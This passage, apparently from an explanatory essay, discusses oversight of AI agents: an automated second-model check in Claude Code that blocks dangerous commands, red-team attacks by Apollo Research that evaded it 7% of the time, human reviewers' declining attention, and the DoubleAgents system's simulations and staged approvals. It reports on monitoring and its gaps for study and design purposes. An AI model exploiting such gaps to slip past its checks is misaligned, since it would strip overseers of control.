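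Another approach is to have a second model review the commands. The automated check in Claude Code examines each command before it runs and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. In Anthropic's experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline during long sessions. The testers caught only six of the commands it missed, so combining their reviews with the automated check would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943 out of 1,053.

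This check mainly guards against harm. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, designed attacks to get past it, and the check still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had improved it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. A safe command can also fail to do what the user wanted, and a second model that sees only the original request may be unable to detect this.

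Using a second model to review code hasn't removed the need for human attention. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, found no support for the idea that AI review eliminates the strain of reviewing so much AI-assisted code. An abstract on Hugging Face reports that reviews involving AI agents reach decisions faster but are not consistently better. The second model may be most useful when it prompts a person to look at the code. One developer in the survey described going to the line an AI comment referred to, then either reaching their own conclusion or asking the AI a follow-up question.

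Trial runs address a different problem, which is that some facts appear only once the work begins. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that organizes a series of talks by email. Before it writes to anyone, the user can watch it deal with simulated speakers, and a simulated day takes one or two minutes. In the paper's example, a student called Lee is afraid of offending a famous professor with an email that can't be unsent. The simulation shows Lee how the system would follow up if the professor didn't answer.

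During the trial, another speaker asks to give the talk by video. None of the system's rules covers this, so the system stops and asks Lee. Lee allows it, and the system saves the answer as a new rule. A list of requirements written in advance could easily have missed this request. But the simulated speakers can surprise Lee only with behavior that a language model generates, so the real ones may still do something that no rule covers.

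The system also asks for approval in stages. Lee first approves the plan to ask everyone for their available dates, then the list of people to contact, then the wording of each email. A misunderstanding about the purpose can come up at the first stage, before the system has written any emails. Staged approval works partly like an exchange, because each reply affects what the system does next.

Each added stage also gives the user another request to approve. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more requests, so a plan with 50 approval points might get less scrutiny than one with three. In a two-day study of ten people by Long and colleagues, participants grew more comfortable handing work to the system but still wanted control over unusual cases. Questions such as whether a speaker may appear by video suit this preference because they come up rarely and the user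 can't answer them by clicking "approve".
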